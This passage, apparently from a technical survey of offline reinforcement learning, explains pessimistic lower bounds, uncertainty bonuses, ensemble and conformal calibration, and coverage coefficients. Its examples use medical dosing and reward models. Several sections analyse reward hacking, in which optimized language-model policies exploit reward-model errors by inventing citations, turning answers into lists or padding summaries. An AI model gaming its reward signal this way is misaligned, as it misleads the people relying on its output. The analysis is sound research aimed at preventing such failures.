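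A policy that always gives this type of response has an error of 3. Its density ratio on these responses is 1,000, so the change-of-measure bound allows an error of up to sqrt(1000 × 0.01) = 3.16, and the example comes close to this worst case.

Now suppose the company subtracts 0.2, twice the root-mean-square error, from every score. This margin is wide enough for nearly every response in the log, but 15 times too small for the responses the policy gives. It also doesn't change the choice, because every score drops by the same amount. If an answer with invented citations deserves 0 points but receives 3, it still ranks above the best honest answer, which deserves and receives 2, because the subtraction lowers their scores to 2.8 and 1.8.

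A larger multiple of the average error wouldn't reliably fix the problem, because with the same held-out error of 0.01, a response type that makes up 0.01% of the log could be overrated by as much as 10. A held-out set of 10,000 responses would include about ten with invented citations, all overrated by 3. Anyone who checked that type separately would notice the error, but responses aren't labelled with the weaknesses that an optimizer will later find.

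In the 100-arm example, a policy that always picks one arm also moves far from the log, with a density ratio of 100. But the overestimate of the best-looking arm falls from 0.25 with 100 records per arm to 0.025 with 10,000. This overestimate comes from estimation uncertainty, the error due to having finitely many samples, so it shrinks as more data of the same kind arrive. By contrast, a reward model that cannot tell invented citations from real ones may overrate the invented ones by 3 points however large the log becomes.

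An uncertainty bonus computed from the log misses the shift the policy causes if it is right only on average over the log, or if it relies on an assumption that fails where the policy goes. A bonus that meets Jin and colleagues' definition covers every policy, however far it moves from the log.

### Counts and linear features

The simplest valid bonus depends on how many records each state-action pair has:

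Γ(s, a) = c / √N(s, a).

N(s, a) is the number of records of the pair (s, a), and c depends on the noise and on how many pairs the bound has to cover. It grows slowly with the number of pairs. With normal noise of standard deviation 1, c is about 3.5 for 100 pairs and 5.5 for a million. Where there are no records, the bonus is infinite, and the learner has to assume the lowest possible value. That bound is valid, but it gives no information about whether the untried action is good.

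Count bonuses also rely on a condition that Jin and colleagues call compliance, which means that the reward and the next state may depend on the past only through the recorded state and action. Doctors can choose treatments however they like under this condition, as long as they act on recorded information. Suppose instead that doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked stronger, and nobody recorded how the patients looked. As records accumulated, the drug's average result would settle on a value that is too high, while the count bonus shrank towards zero.

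The estimate also has to be an average of the pair's own records. In a log of a million responses, about 1,000 would contain invented citations, and with c = 5.5 their bonus would be 0.17. That margin is valid for the average human rating of those 1,000 responses, but not for the reward model's score, which comes from parameters fitted to all million responses and is 3 points too high.

When there are too many state-action pairs to count, the learner has to generalize, and its bonus has to generalize as well. Jin and colleagues work this out for linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in a known vector of d features φ(s, a). They use what is known as an elliptical bonus:

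Γ(s, a) = β · sqrt( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a) ),

where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the log plus a small regularization term. With K logged runs of H steps, β is of order dH · sqrt(log(dHK/ξ)). The bonus is large in feature directions that the log rarely contains.

The bound holds for all actions at once because every prediction error comes from the same error in the weights. In the one-step case, a linear model with estimated weights ŵ and true weights w has the error φᵀ(ŵ − w) at φ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most sqrt(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) times the length of ŵ − w as measured by Λ. That length doesn't depend on φ, so if it is below β, the error is at most β sqrt(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) for every φ, including those that never appear in the log.

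In the dosing problem from the previous section, the log contains doses of 1 and 3 units in equal numbers, and the features are 1 and the dose. With n records, the elliptical bonus at dose x is about β · sqrt((1 + (x − 2)²)/n). At 4 units, a dose nobody has tried, the bonus is only 1.6 times its value at the logged dose of 3, and it goes to zero as more patients receive 1 or 3 units. If the drug's effect is linear, this is correct, because the effect of 4 units can be estimated from the logged doses. If 4 units are toxic, the linear prediction is wrong, but the bonus still shrinks to zero. The square-root factor is computed from the features alone, so even a visibly poor fit to the observed results would not enlarge it.

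Gaussian processes extend the same idea to flexible functions. Guo (2026), in *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*, subtracts a multiple of the posterior standard deviation from each value estimate. Guo describes the result as a decision rule, which is a valid lower confidence bound only under the corresponding statistical assumptions.

Reward models can have bonuses of this kind too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a reward model as a linear function of features taken from a language model, with 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B. An elliptical bonus on these features is valid only if true quality is linear in them. If the language model represents real and invented citations in almost the same way, the bonus will be almost as small for invented citations as for real ones, which are common in the log.

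### Disagreement between models

Deng and colleagues point out that counts and closed-form bonuses are impractical when a deep network learns its own features. The usual substitute is an ensemble of networks trained with different random seeds or on different resamplings of the data. The learner uses the spread of their predictions as its bonus. This is valid only if the spread, multiplied by some known factor, is at least as large as the ensemble's actual error, and training the networks does not ensure that it is.

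An ensemble can reveal only the errors on which its members differ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show this for ensembles of reward models and automated judges. Suppose the error of member j on a response is c + u_j, where c is common to all J members and the parts u_j are independent. Then

variance of the ensemble mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(u),

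where disagreement is the variance of the scores across members. If c has a standard deviation of 1 point, each u_j has one of 0.2 and there are five members, the ensemble mean is typically off by about 1 point while its members differ by about 0.18. Adding more members removes only the individual errors.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can recover the common error from the scores alone. Adding any function of the response that averages zero to the true quality, and subtracting it from every member's error, leaves all the scores unchanged. Determining which version of the true quality is correct therefore requires outside evidence, such as an exact checker. A stronger judge model helps less than it seems to, because noise in its ratings can't be distinguished from an error that all members share.

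How much this limits ensembles in practice depends on how much of the error their members share. The most direct tests come from model-based offline learning, in which the learner fits a model of the environment's transitions and trains a policy inside that model. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compared several ensemble penalties with the true error of the transition model on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

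They ran two tests. In the easier one, they trained models on one dataset and measured their errors on datasets that other policies had collected. In the harder one, they trained policies inside the model with no penalty and kept the five whose returns the model overstated most. They then replayed these policies' imagined steps in the real simulator and compared the predicted next states with the actual ones. This test measures errors under the kind of shift that an optimizer causes.

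On HalfCheetah, the rank correlation between the ensemble's standard deviation and the true error was 0.82 in the easier test and 0.61 in the harder one. On Hopper, it was 0.79 in both. Optimization against the model therefore weakened the correlation on HalfCheetah but not on Hopper. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes prediction error away from the data as typically highly correlated with this kind of uncertainty, and Lu and colleagues' figures mostly support that.

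A high correlation between bonus and error means only that larger errors tend to come with larger bonuses, whereas an uncertainty quantifier also has to be large enough to bound the error. When Lu and colleagues tuned their method for each dataset, the best weight on the ensemble's standard deviation was 4.5 on one Hopper dataset and 37 on another. The standard deviation is hard to interpret as a bound on error when the same robot needs such different weights. The largest errors were also hard to isolate. For the worst 1% of steps, the average precision was 0.25, so roughly three out of four flagged steps were false alarms.

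Even so, the penalties improved the learned policies. A method that used the ensemble's standard deviation as the penalty, longer simulated runs and one setting for all tasks had an average benchmark score 43% higher than MOPO, an earlier method whose settings had been tuned separately for each task.

Ensemble spread also doesn't measure distance from the data. Lu and colleagues found that it detects large prediction errors better than it detects steps far from any logged one. This is sometimes useful, because a model can predict correctly far from its training data, and a policy should be free to go where it does. But it is dangerous when the network maps distant inputs to similar internal features, because all the ensemble members are then confident without good reason.

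*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) even reports that three reward models disagreed more about policies whose responses lay closer to their training data. But the paper compares only three policies, and three values fall into a given order by chance one time in six.

### When reward models share their errors

The two best-known studies of reward model ensembles reach different conclusions. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same preference data with different random seeds. They used a larger "gold" reward model to supply the preferences and later judge the results, which made true quality easy to measure. In one condition, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

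They then sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest conservative score, which was either the lowest of the five scores or their mean minus a multiple of their variance. This did not cause overoptimization, in which true quality falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. Choosing by the plain mean did cause overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Conservative scores also helped in reinforcement learning, which can move the policy further from the starting model, but there they prevented overoptimization only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from that model.

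Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks and varied the ensemble more. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. These had similar accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point among the largest models. But when two of these with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time on both human-preference tasks.

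This disagreement carried useful information. With the largest reward models, an ensemble with varied pretraining produced summaries that beat the starting model's 90% of the time, as judged by a bigger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for the average single model. The ensemble figures use the plain mean of the scores. Subtracting the standard deviation made little difference, so most of the benefit came from averaging rather than from using disagreement as a bonus.

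But the members also shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy for helpfulness against the ensemble, about half of its answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% of responses in the preference data. The same happened when they trained against each of three of the five members alone. Policies trained to summarize wrote summaries twice as long as before, and policies trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. The researchers explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but understate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

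The source of the data probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues drew their training pairs from the starting language model, so when they sampled many responses and kept the best one, they were choosing among responses like those in the training data. Their true reward was also a neural network, which may be easier for another neural network to imitate than human judgement is. Eisenstein and colleagues mostly used preference data from other sources, and their clearest failures came from reinforcement learning, which moves the policy much further from the starting model.

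Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly, even when their members share no errors. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with five members the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. An optimizer can exploit this error too, because maximizing the score minus the bonus favours responses whose bonus is too small by chance. If the members' scores are independent and normal, five of them will understate the variance by a factor of ten or more on about 1.7% of responses. Among 1,000 candidates, about 17 would therefore have a bonus that is far too small.

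Because ensembles are unreliable, Deng and colleagues add a second safeguard. Early in training, their method penalizes the policy for departing from the logged actions, and it gradually removes this penalty as the uncertainty estimates improve.

### Calibration under a shift of one's own making

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to build intervals around any model's predictions. The simplest version computes the size of the model's error on each held-out example, takes roughly the 90th percentile of those sizes, and extends the interval that far on either side of each new prediction. If new examples come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, at least 90% of the intervals contain the true value.

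For the reward model with the invented citations, this gives an interval of about ±0.05 if the errors on other responses are roughly normal. The interval covers at least 90% of the logged responses but none of the new policy's responses.

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) studies this failure in protein design, where engineers train a model on measured proteins and then use it to propose better ones. The paper calls this situation feedback covariate shift, because the relation between a protein and its properties stays fixed but the training data influence which proteins are tested next. Its solution weights each held-out error by the density ratio between the design procedure and the training distribution.

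In the citation example, the weight is 1,000 for responses with invented citations and zero for all others. The interval then widens to ±3, which is right. It needs at least nine held-out responses of this type, because with fewer the method cannot guarantee 90% and returns an infinite interval. A held-out set of 10,000 responses would have about ten. (This version needs held-out data that played no part in training. For small datasets, Fannjiang and colleagues instead work out how the design distribution would change if each training example were left out.)

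They tested the method on fluorescent proteins with 13 variable sites, for which earlier work had measured all 2^13 = 8,192 variants. They trained on 96 to 384 of these variants and sampled new designs with probability proportional to exp(λ · predicted brightness), so a larger λ means stronger optimization. In 2,000 trials per setting, the intervals for one measure of brightness contained the true value close to 90% of the time, and at most 92.4%. The intervals widened as λ rose, and with little data and strong optimization, many covered the entire range of measured values.

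A second experiment, on virus shells for gene therapy, used a neural network and more than 8 million labelled sequences. Coverage was again close to 90%, but at the strongest setting, λ = 7, more than 17% of designs received an infinite interval. The method remained valid because it gave infinite intervals to designs about which the data provided too little information.

These successes depended on known density ratios. Protein engineers choose the sampling distribution for new designs and often know how the training sequences arose. A hospital knows its new policy but has to estimate how its doctors chose treatments, and over many steps the ratios can become very large. The method also requires every possible design to have nonzero probability under the training distribution, so it cannot calibrate predictions for actions that the logging policy never took.

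Even with correct weights, a conformal interval is also not an uncertainty quantifier in Jin and colleagues' sense, because its 90% coverage is an average over training sets and designs. The misses may be concentrated among the designs with the highest predictions. If an engineer computes intervals for 1,000 designs and makes only the one with the highest lower limit, the guarantee does not apply to that design, because choosing it was another optimization step.

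Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using their intervals to decide how strongly to optimize, for example by choosing λ = 4 or 5 for the virus shells. If an engineer chooses λ using the same data, the 90% guarantee for each fixed λ may not hold for the chosen one.

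## How does pessimism reduce what the data must cover?

A learner that maximizes a valid lower bound on value only needs its data to cover the comparator policy, the policy it is meant to match. This requirement, called single-policy coverage, is weaker than all-policy coverage.

### The lower-bound argument

In a bandit, let R(a) be the true mean reward of arm a and R̂(a) its average in the log. Suppose the bonus Γ(a) is valid, so that R̂(a) is within Γ(a) of R(a) for every arm at once. The lower bound R⁻(a) = R̂(a) − Γ(a) is then never above R(a). If the learner picks the arm â with the highest lower bound, then for any comparator arm k,

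R(k) − R(â) ≤ R(k) − R⁻(â) ≤ R(k) − R⁻(k) ≤ 2Γ(k).

The first step holds because R⁻(â) is at most R(â), and the second because no arm has a higher lower bound than â. The loss depends only on the comparator's bonus, however uncertain the other arms are.

Suppose the good drug, worth 1, has 10,000 records, and the useless drug has only one, a lucky result of 1.4. With the count bonus 3.5/√N, the lower bounds are about 0.965 and −2.1, so the hospital picks the good drug. By this argument, the hospital is guaranteed to lose at most 0.07 relative to that drug, and adding dozens of other barely tested drugs would not change this bound.

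If a third drug is worth 2 but has only four records, which happen to average 2, its bonus is 1.75 and its lower bound is 0.25. The hospital therefore still picks the good drug, which is worth one point less than the third. This loss is within the guarantee, which only ensures that the hospital's choice is at most 3.5 worse than the third drug.

For policies, let L(π) be any number computed from the log that is at most J(π) for every candidate π. If π̂ maximizes L, the same steps give, for any comparator π_c,

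J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π_c) − L(π̂) ≤ J(π_c) − L(π_c).

L has to be valid for every candidate, but it has to be close to the truth only for the comparator.

The bonuses of Jin and colleagues fit this pattern. If the bonus Γ is valid and the policy is greedy, only the intrinsic-uncertainty term of their decomposition can be positive. The Bellman error never falls below −2Γ, so this term is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the average of Γ over the comparator policy's visits.

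### What a covered optimal policy is worth

Rashidinejad and colleagues derived convergence rates from this argument. They use C* for the concentrability coefficient of an optimal policy, which equals 1 when the log contains only optimal behaviour and grows as the share of other behaviour increases. In a bandit, C* is one divided by the best arm's share of the log. The best arm therefore has about N/C* of the N records, and its bonus is of order √(C*/N).

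The table compares the expected loss of the lower-bound rule with the smallest loss any method could guarantee. S is the number of states, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the formulas leave out constants and logarithms.

| Setting | Lower-bound rule | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, C* ≥ 2 | √(C*/N) | √(C*/N) |
| Bandit, 1 < C* < 2 | √(C*/N) | exponentially small in N |
| Contextual bandit, S ≥ 2 | √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N | the same |
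| Markov decision process, C* within about 1/N of 1 | S/((1 − γ)⁴N) | at least S/((1 − γ)²N) + √(S(C* − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)) |
| Markov decision process, larger C* | √(SC*/((1 − γ)⁵N)) | at least the same expression as in the row above |

Without pessimism, a small C* doesn't help, because the learner can choose a bad arm after a single lucky reward, no matter how many records it has of the best arm.

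The second row is surprising. When C* is below 2, the best arm makes up more than half of the log, so a learner can find it by ignoring the rewards and picking the arm with the most records. With C* = 1.5 and 200 records, this rule's expected loss is below 0.00001, while √(C*/N) is about 0.09. The lower-bound rule does worse because it uses noisy rewards. If the second arm is only slightly worse than the first, noise can give the second arm the higher lower bound.

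Larger bonuses make the lower-bound rule behave more like the most-played rule, because they lower the estimates for arms with few records by more. But Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no bonus size is best for both kinds of log. A bonus large enough to give exponentially small losses at C* = 1.5 makes the losses at C* = 6 shrink more slowly than 1/√N. The most-played rule also works only if someone knows that the doctors usually choose correctly. If they prescribe a useless drug out of habit, the rule will copy them no matter how many records there are.

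In a contextual bandit, each patient has a state, but the treatment doesn't affect later states. In this setting the lower-bound rule is optimal for every C*, up to logarithmic factors, and its loss changes smoothly between imitation and general offline learning as C* rises from 1. With 100 types of patient and 10,000 records, the formula gives a loss of 0.01 at C* = 1, the same as for copying an expert. The loss is 0.02 at C* = 1.01 and 0.11 at C* = 2.

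The rule imitates good doctors even though it isn't explicitly designed to. If the best treatment for some type of patient has at least ten times as many records as all the alternatives together, its bonus is so much smaller than theirs that the rule almost always picks it. The remaining S/N term comes from patients whose best treatment never appears in the log. When there are several types of patient, one type can be rare enough to be missing from the log, so no method achieves the exponential rate of the one-state bandit.

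The most-played rule can fail here even when C* is below 2, and its loss can stay at C* − 1 or more even with unlimited data. Suppose C* is 1.1, and one condition affects just under 10% of future patients but accounts for 18% of the log. Doctors can treat everyone else perfectly and still give these patients the worse treatment slightly more than half the time, so the rule chooses that treatment for all of them. This example depends on the log over-representing the condition. If the mix of patients were the same in the log as in future, a C* below 2 would mean that doctors chose correctly more than half the time for every type of patient.

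For Markov decision processes, the lower-bound rule's guarantee in the table requires (1/(1 − γ))² times as much data as the lower limit, or 10,000 times as much at γ = 0.99. Part of the excess comes from splitting the log into separate pieces for successive rounds of value iteration, which keeps the proof simple. At γ = 0.99, a log of a million records would yield almost 1,400 pieces of about 720 records each. The rest of the excess comes from bonuses sized as if the next state's value could vary over its whole range.

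Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed both sources of waste. Their algorithm reuses the whole log in every round and sets each bonus from the estimated variance of the next state's value. To come within ε of the optimal return, it needs about

S · C*_clipped / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

records, up to logarithms. C*_clipped is the clipped ratio from the discussion of coverage measures, which never exceeds C*. Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower limit.

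With 1,000 states, γ = 0.99, a coefficient of 2 and an allowed loss of 10 points out of 100, this formula gives 20 million records, compared with 200 billion under the earlier guarantee. Some previous methods had the same leading term but reached the optimal rate only with logs of about 20 trillion records in this example. Li and colleagues' result holds at every level of accuracy. It doesn't include the faster 1/N rate for nearly expert logs, and Rashidinejad and colleagues only conjectured the exact rate for C* slightly above 1.

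### Why the coefficient cannot serve as the penalty

All these methods count records of individual states, which is impossible when there are too many states. An alternative could start from the error bound for Bellman residual minimization, which grows with √C_π, widen it to hold for all policies at once, and subtract it from each policy's estimated return. This would give a valid lower bound on each policy's return, and the learned policy's return would be below the comparator's by at most twice the comparator's error bound.

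Jiang and Xie explain why this works in a bandit but not in general. In a bandit, if a drug appears in 1% of the log, the policy that always prescribes it has a C_π of 100, which can be calculated from the log alone. With several steps, C_π depends on which states the policy reaches, and therefore on the unknown transition probabilities.

Suppose kidney failure accounts for 0.1% of logged hours. If a new treatment policy leaves that share unchanged, the density ratio for kidney failure is 1, but if it raises the share to 20%, the ratio is 200. To set a penalty based on this ratio, the hospital would need to know the new policy's effects, but it wanted a penalty because its log has few records of those effects.

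### The worst value function consistent with the log

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a lower bound that doesn't require anyone to know C_π. For each policy π, they keep every value function that the log hasn't ruled out:

F_π = all f in F whose estimated mean squared Bellman error on the log is at most ε₀.

This set is called the version space of π. The lower bound is the smallest return that any function in it predicts:

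L(π) = min over f in F_π of J_f(π).

If ε₀ is large enough to allow for sampling error, F_π contains the true value function Q^π, so L(π) is at most J(π). The learner then picks the policy with the highest L.

The hospital's risky drug combination appears in only 0.1% of logged hours. An aggressive policy uses it 20% of the time and has a true return of 50. One function in the version space overrates the combination by 0.5 per hour and predicts a return of 60 for this policy, while another underrates it by as much and predicts 40. Both have a mean squared Bellman error of only 0.00025 on the log. A cautious policy never uses the combination, and every function in its version space predicts a return of about 55. A learner that used only the first function would choose the aggressive policy and lose about 5 points. Xie and colleagues' rule compares the policies' lowest predictions, 40 and about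 55, and selects the cautious policy.

The coefficient appears only in the proof. Every function in F_π has a true mean squared Bellman error of at most about 2ε₀ on the log, so for the comparator, the telescoping lemma and the change of distribution give

J(π_c) − L(π_c) ≤ sqrt(2ε₀ · C_{π_c}) / (1 − γ).

With ε₀ of order V_max² · log(|F||Π|/δ)/n, the final guarantee is

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≲ V_max/(1 − γ) · sqrt(C_{π_c} · log(|F||Π|/δ) / n).

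This guarantee is the same as the older all-policy one, except that it uses the comparator's coefficient, C_{π_c}, instead of the largest coefficient of any policy. The Bellman-error ratio can replace C_{π_c}, as it could replace the coefficient for a single fixed policy.

Jiang and Xie's version of the theorem also needs weaker assumptions about the function class. Bellman completeness is needed only for the comparator π_c, to make L(π_c) close to the policy's true value. For every other policy π, F only has to contain Q^π (realizability), which makes L(π) a valid lower bound.

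Subtracting a bonus at each state-action pair can produce a function outside the class F, so analyses of such methods typically assume that F contains the one-step update of every function, including those outside F. When F is linear, this holds only if the environment is a linear Markov decision process. Xie and colleagues avoid this assumption by lower-bounding only the overall return, rather than the value at every pair. In linear problems with few actions, their method also needs about d times fewer records for the same error guarantee, where d is the number of features.

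The threshold ε₀ is hard to set in practice. When F contains every Q^π exactly, Xie and colleagues' proof uses

ε₀ = 139 · V_max² · log(|F||Π|/δ) / n.

With V_max = 100 and the logarithm equal to 10, it would take about 56 billion logged hours to reduce ε₀ to 0.00025, the error of the two wrong functions in the example. With fewer hours, the set would contain functions much more pessimistic than the one predicting 40. A hospital would have to choose a smaller threshold by judgement, and the proof would not cover that choice.

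### A version that computers can run

Checking every policy against every consistent value function is also infeasible for large classes. Xie and colleagues therefore propose pessimistic soft policy iteration, or PSPI. It starts from a policy π₁ that chooses actions uniformly at random, and repeats two steps:

1. Find the function f_k that minimizes J_f(π_k) plus λ times the estimated Bellman error of f. This is a pessimistic estimate for the current policy, with a penalty in place of the strict threshold.
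2. Make each action's new probability proportional to π_k(a | s) · exp(η · f_k(s, a)), so that actions with higher pessimistic values become more likely.

The output is a random mixture that picks one of the policies π₁, …, π_K at the start of each run and follows it throughout.

The second step must update the policy gradually because f_k is computed only after π_k is fixed. Ideally π_k would be greedy with respect to f_k, but changing π_k would change f_k. The exponential update is a standard online learning method for choosing well against a sequence of functions revealed one at a time. On average over K rounds, it does almost as well as any fixed comparator, with a gap that shrinks like sqrt(log|A|/K), where |A| is the number of actions.

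More rounds also create more possible policies, and the proof has to cover all of them. Balancing the two effects gives an error of order n^(−1/5) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving the error takes 32 times as much data instead of four times. For linear function classes, the rate improves to n^(−1/3), and the first step becomes a convex problem that standard software can solve. Xie and colleagues regard their general analysis as conservative, so PSPI may need less data than it suggests. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for learning from preferences, uses consistency-based pessimism as its base algorithm.

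### Pessimism over models of the environment

*Pessimistic Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) applies the same idea to transition models. The method fits a model to the log by maximum likelihood and keeps every model in the class whose predictions are close to the fitted model's on the logged data. It then computes each policy's lowest return under any of the remaining models and chooses the policy whose lowest return is highest.

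The proof assumes that the class contains the true model but doesn't need Bellman completeness. The same set of models is used for every policy, so the error bound doesn't grow with the number of policies. The learner can even compete with policies that base decisions on a patient's whole history. These advantages depend on a strong assumption, since a class that contains the true transition probabilities must describe far more about patients than one that contains only value functions.

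Pessimism can work even if the set of models leaves out the true one, as long as the resulting value estimate is low enough. *Achieving the Asymptotically Minimax Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang et al., 2024) uses a smaller set that need not contain the true transitions. With enough data, its method matches the best possible dependence on S, C* and the horizon.

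### What the guarantee promises

Write error(C_π) for the error term in the guarantee. Because the comparator can be any policy in the class, the learned policy satisfies

J(π̂) ≥ max over π of [J(π) − error(C_π)],

with high probability. Suppose error(C_π) is √C_π points. A policy with a return of 60 and a coefficient of 200 guarantees the learner about 46 points, while a policy with a return of 55 and a coefficient of 2 guarantees about 53.6. A treatment worth 80 that no doctor ever tried has an infinite coefficient and guarantees nothing.

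A pessimistic learner performs close to the best policy that the log covers well, which may still be a bad policy. If every doctor in the log gave too small a dose, the learner might find the best of the small doses. More records of the same kind would make that choice more reliable, but the learner would still have no evidence that a larger dose is better.

The log doesn't have to cover all of the comparator's visits. Xie and colleagues' full theorem splits those visits into a part that the log covers and a remainder. The remainder adds an error that depends on how much the functions in F_π disagree there, and the bound uses the split that makes it smallest. But even a small remainder can matter. With γ = 0.99, the first hour of a stay accounts for only 1% of discounted time, but if the comparator's first treatment is missing from the log, the functions in F_π may assign it any value from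 0 to 100.

If one policy in the class generated the log, its concentrability coefficient is 1, so with enough data the learned policy should be at most slightly worse than that policy.

A hospital may want to improve on its current protocol using a log from an older one. Maximizing a lower bound on return could then favour a well-documented old treatment over a better current one. In *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023) instead maximize the worst-case improvement in return over a chosen baseline policy, across the models considered. The baseline's improvement over itself is zero in every model, so the maximum is at least zero. If the true model is among those considered, the learned policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline, whatever the log covers. With poor coverage, the learned policy may just be the baseline.

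### Does the log have to cover an optimal policy?

Rashidinejad and colleagues call a finite C* the weakest concentrability requirement. Offline learning needs something like it when we assume nothing about how treatments are related, but not necessarily otherwise. Suppose the logged treatment gives a reward of 0.5, and an unlogged one gives 1 in one world and 0 in another. The log is the same in both worlds, so a learner chooses the unlogged treatment with the same probability p in each. Compared with always choosing the better treatment, it loses 0.5(1 − p) on average in the first world and 0.5p in the second, so it loses at least 0.25 in one of them.

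But C* can be infinite even when learning is easy, for example when the optimal policy visits an unlogged state-action pair so rarely that the pair hardly affects the policy's return. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that their condition can be relaxed to ignore a small fraction of the optimal policy's visits.

Feature coverage is a more important exception. In the dosing example, the log contains only doses of 1 and 3 units. If the effect rises linearly with the dose and 4 units is the highest dose allowed, the optimal policy always gives 4 units, and C* is infinite. Xie and colleagues' bound for linear classes instead depends on the average of sqrt(φᵀΣ_D⁻¹φ) over the comparator's visits, which is √5, or about 2.2. For a linear class, the logged features only need to vary in every direction. The hospital can check this from its data, but it can't check that the effect is linear.

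*Worst-Case Offline Reinforcement Learning with Arbitrary Data Support* (Miyaguchi, 2024) gives a guarantee for any log, but changes the learner's objective to a policy's lowest return over all environments that would produce the same data distribution. Miyaguchi proves that this equals the policy's return in a modified environment, where any state-action pair outside the log's support gives zero reward and ends the run.

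Suppose a policy earns the full reward of 1 every hour and first uses an unlogged drug in hour 25. With γ = 0.99, its ordinary return is 100, but its worst-case return is about 21, from the first 24 hours. For policies that stay within the log's support, the two returns are equal. So if some optimal policy stays within the support, any policy whose worst-case return is close to the best possible is also close to optimal in ordinary return. Otherwise, the result doesn't bound the distance to the true optimum, so it doesn't contradict the example with two worlds.

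The guarantee also still depends on density ratios. In its main form, the required sample size grows with the square of the largest ratio of state frequencies that any candidate policy reaches in the modified environment. With finitely many states and actions, this ratio is always finite, but a state that makes up one millionth of the log can push it to a million. In continuous spaces, it may be infinite. (Miyaguchi also gives refined versions that need less than the largest ratio.)

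Changing the objective is still useful because ordinary coverage often fails for mundane reasons. For example, hospitals may have followed undocumented rules about which drugs to combine, while a learned policy gives every combination some probability. Miyaguchi adds censored or fragmented records and a different mix of incoming patients as reasons, and notes that the coefficient is hard to estimate in any case.

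### How practical methods approximate pessimism

Deep reinforcement learning methods usually replace these lower bounds with a penalty that is easier to compute. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds a term to the usual training loss. The term lowers the values of actions that the current policy favours and raises the values of actions in the log. If the values are stored in a table and the term has weight α, the loss is smallest when each value equals its one-step target minus

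α · (π(a | s)/π_D(a | s) − 1).

If the policy always chooses a treatment, the penalty is 99α when doctors chose it 1% of the time and α when they chose it half the time. The penalty's average over the policy's actions is never negative, so a large enough α makes the policy's estimated value a lower bound on its true value. Unlike a count bonus, the penalty doesn't shrink as records accumulate if α is fixed. Xie and colleagues describe CQL's theory as sound for tables but only heuristically extended to other function classes. With a neural network, lowering the value of one action also changes the values of others.

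In the same year, Yu, Thomas and colleagues proposed MOPO, the model-based method that Lu and colleagues improved on. At each simulated step, MOPO subtracts a penalty for its ensemble's uncertainty from the reward. If the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the model's error, the policy's return in the model is a lower bound on its true return. Jiang and Xie's analysis shows that a safe penalty could exceed the reward itself. If a model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states and returns can reach 100, their bound on the effect is almost 2 points, while the reward for the hour is at most 1. Practitioners therefore tune the penalty, as Lu and colleagues did, but a tuned penalty may be too small to guarantee the lower bound.

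Both methods can work well even without a proof that they will. Rashidinejad and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, methods that keep the policy close to the logged behaviour did better on nearly expert data, while model-based methods did better on randomly collected data. This pattern fits the theory, which covers the range from imitation to general offline learning, but users who don't know what kind of log they have can't use it to choose a method.

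Neural networks also create difficulties for the algorithms that do have proofs. Practical implementations of PSPI update values backwards, from later decisions to earlier ones. Jiang and Xie point out that this fixes the later values before pessimism about the total return can affect them. PSPI also adjusts the action probabilities in each state separately, while a policy network shares its parameters across states. Improving the network's choice for one patient can worsen it for another, and the learner has to weigh the two by their frequency in the log instead of their frequency under the comparator. Jiang and Xie describe handling such policies efficiently as an open problem.

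## When is good coverage still not enough?

The guarantees for pessimistic learners require both that the log cover the comparator policy and that the function class satisfy Bellman completeness, at least for that policy. Without Bellman completeness, a learner can be unable to choose between two treatments even when the log covers every policy well. In some environments, no log covers every policy well.

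### Environments that no dataset can cover

In the complete tree described earlier, the all-policy coefficient is at least |A|^H for any log, where |A| is the number of actions and H the number of steps. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, used this tree to prove a lower bound on the amount of data needed. Every final state in their version gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except one, which gives it with probability 1/2 + ε. Finding that state is as hard as finding the best of |A|^H slot machines, and takes at least on the order of |A|^H · log(1/δ)/ε² samples. With a choice of two treatments each hour for 24 hours and ε = 0.1, that is about 1.7 billion samples, before multiplying by log(1/δ).

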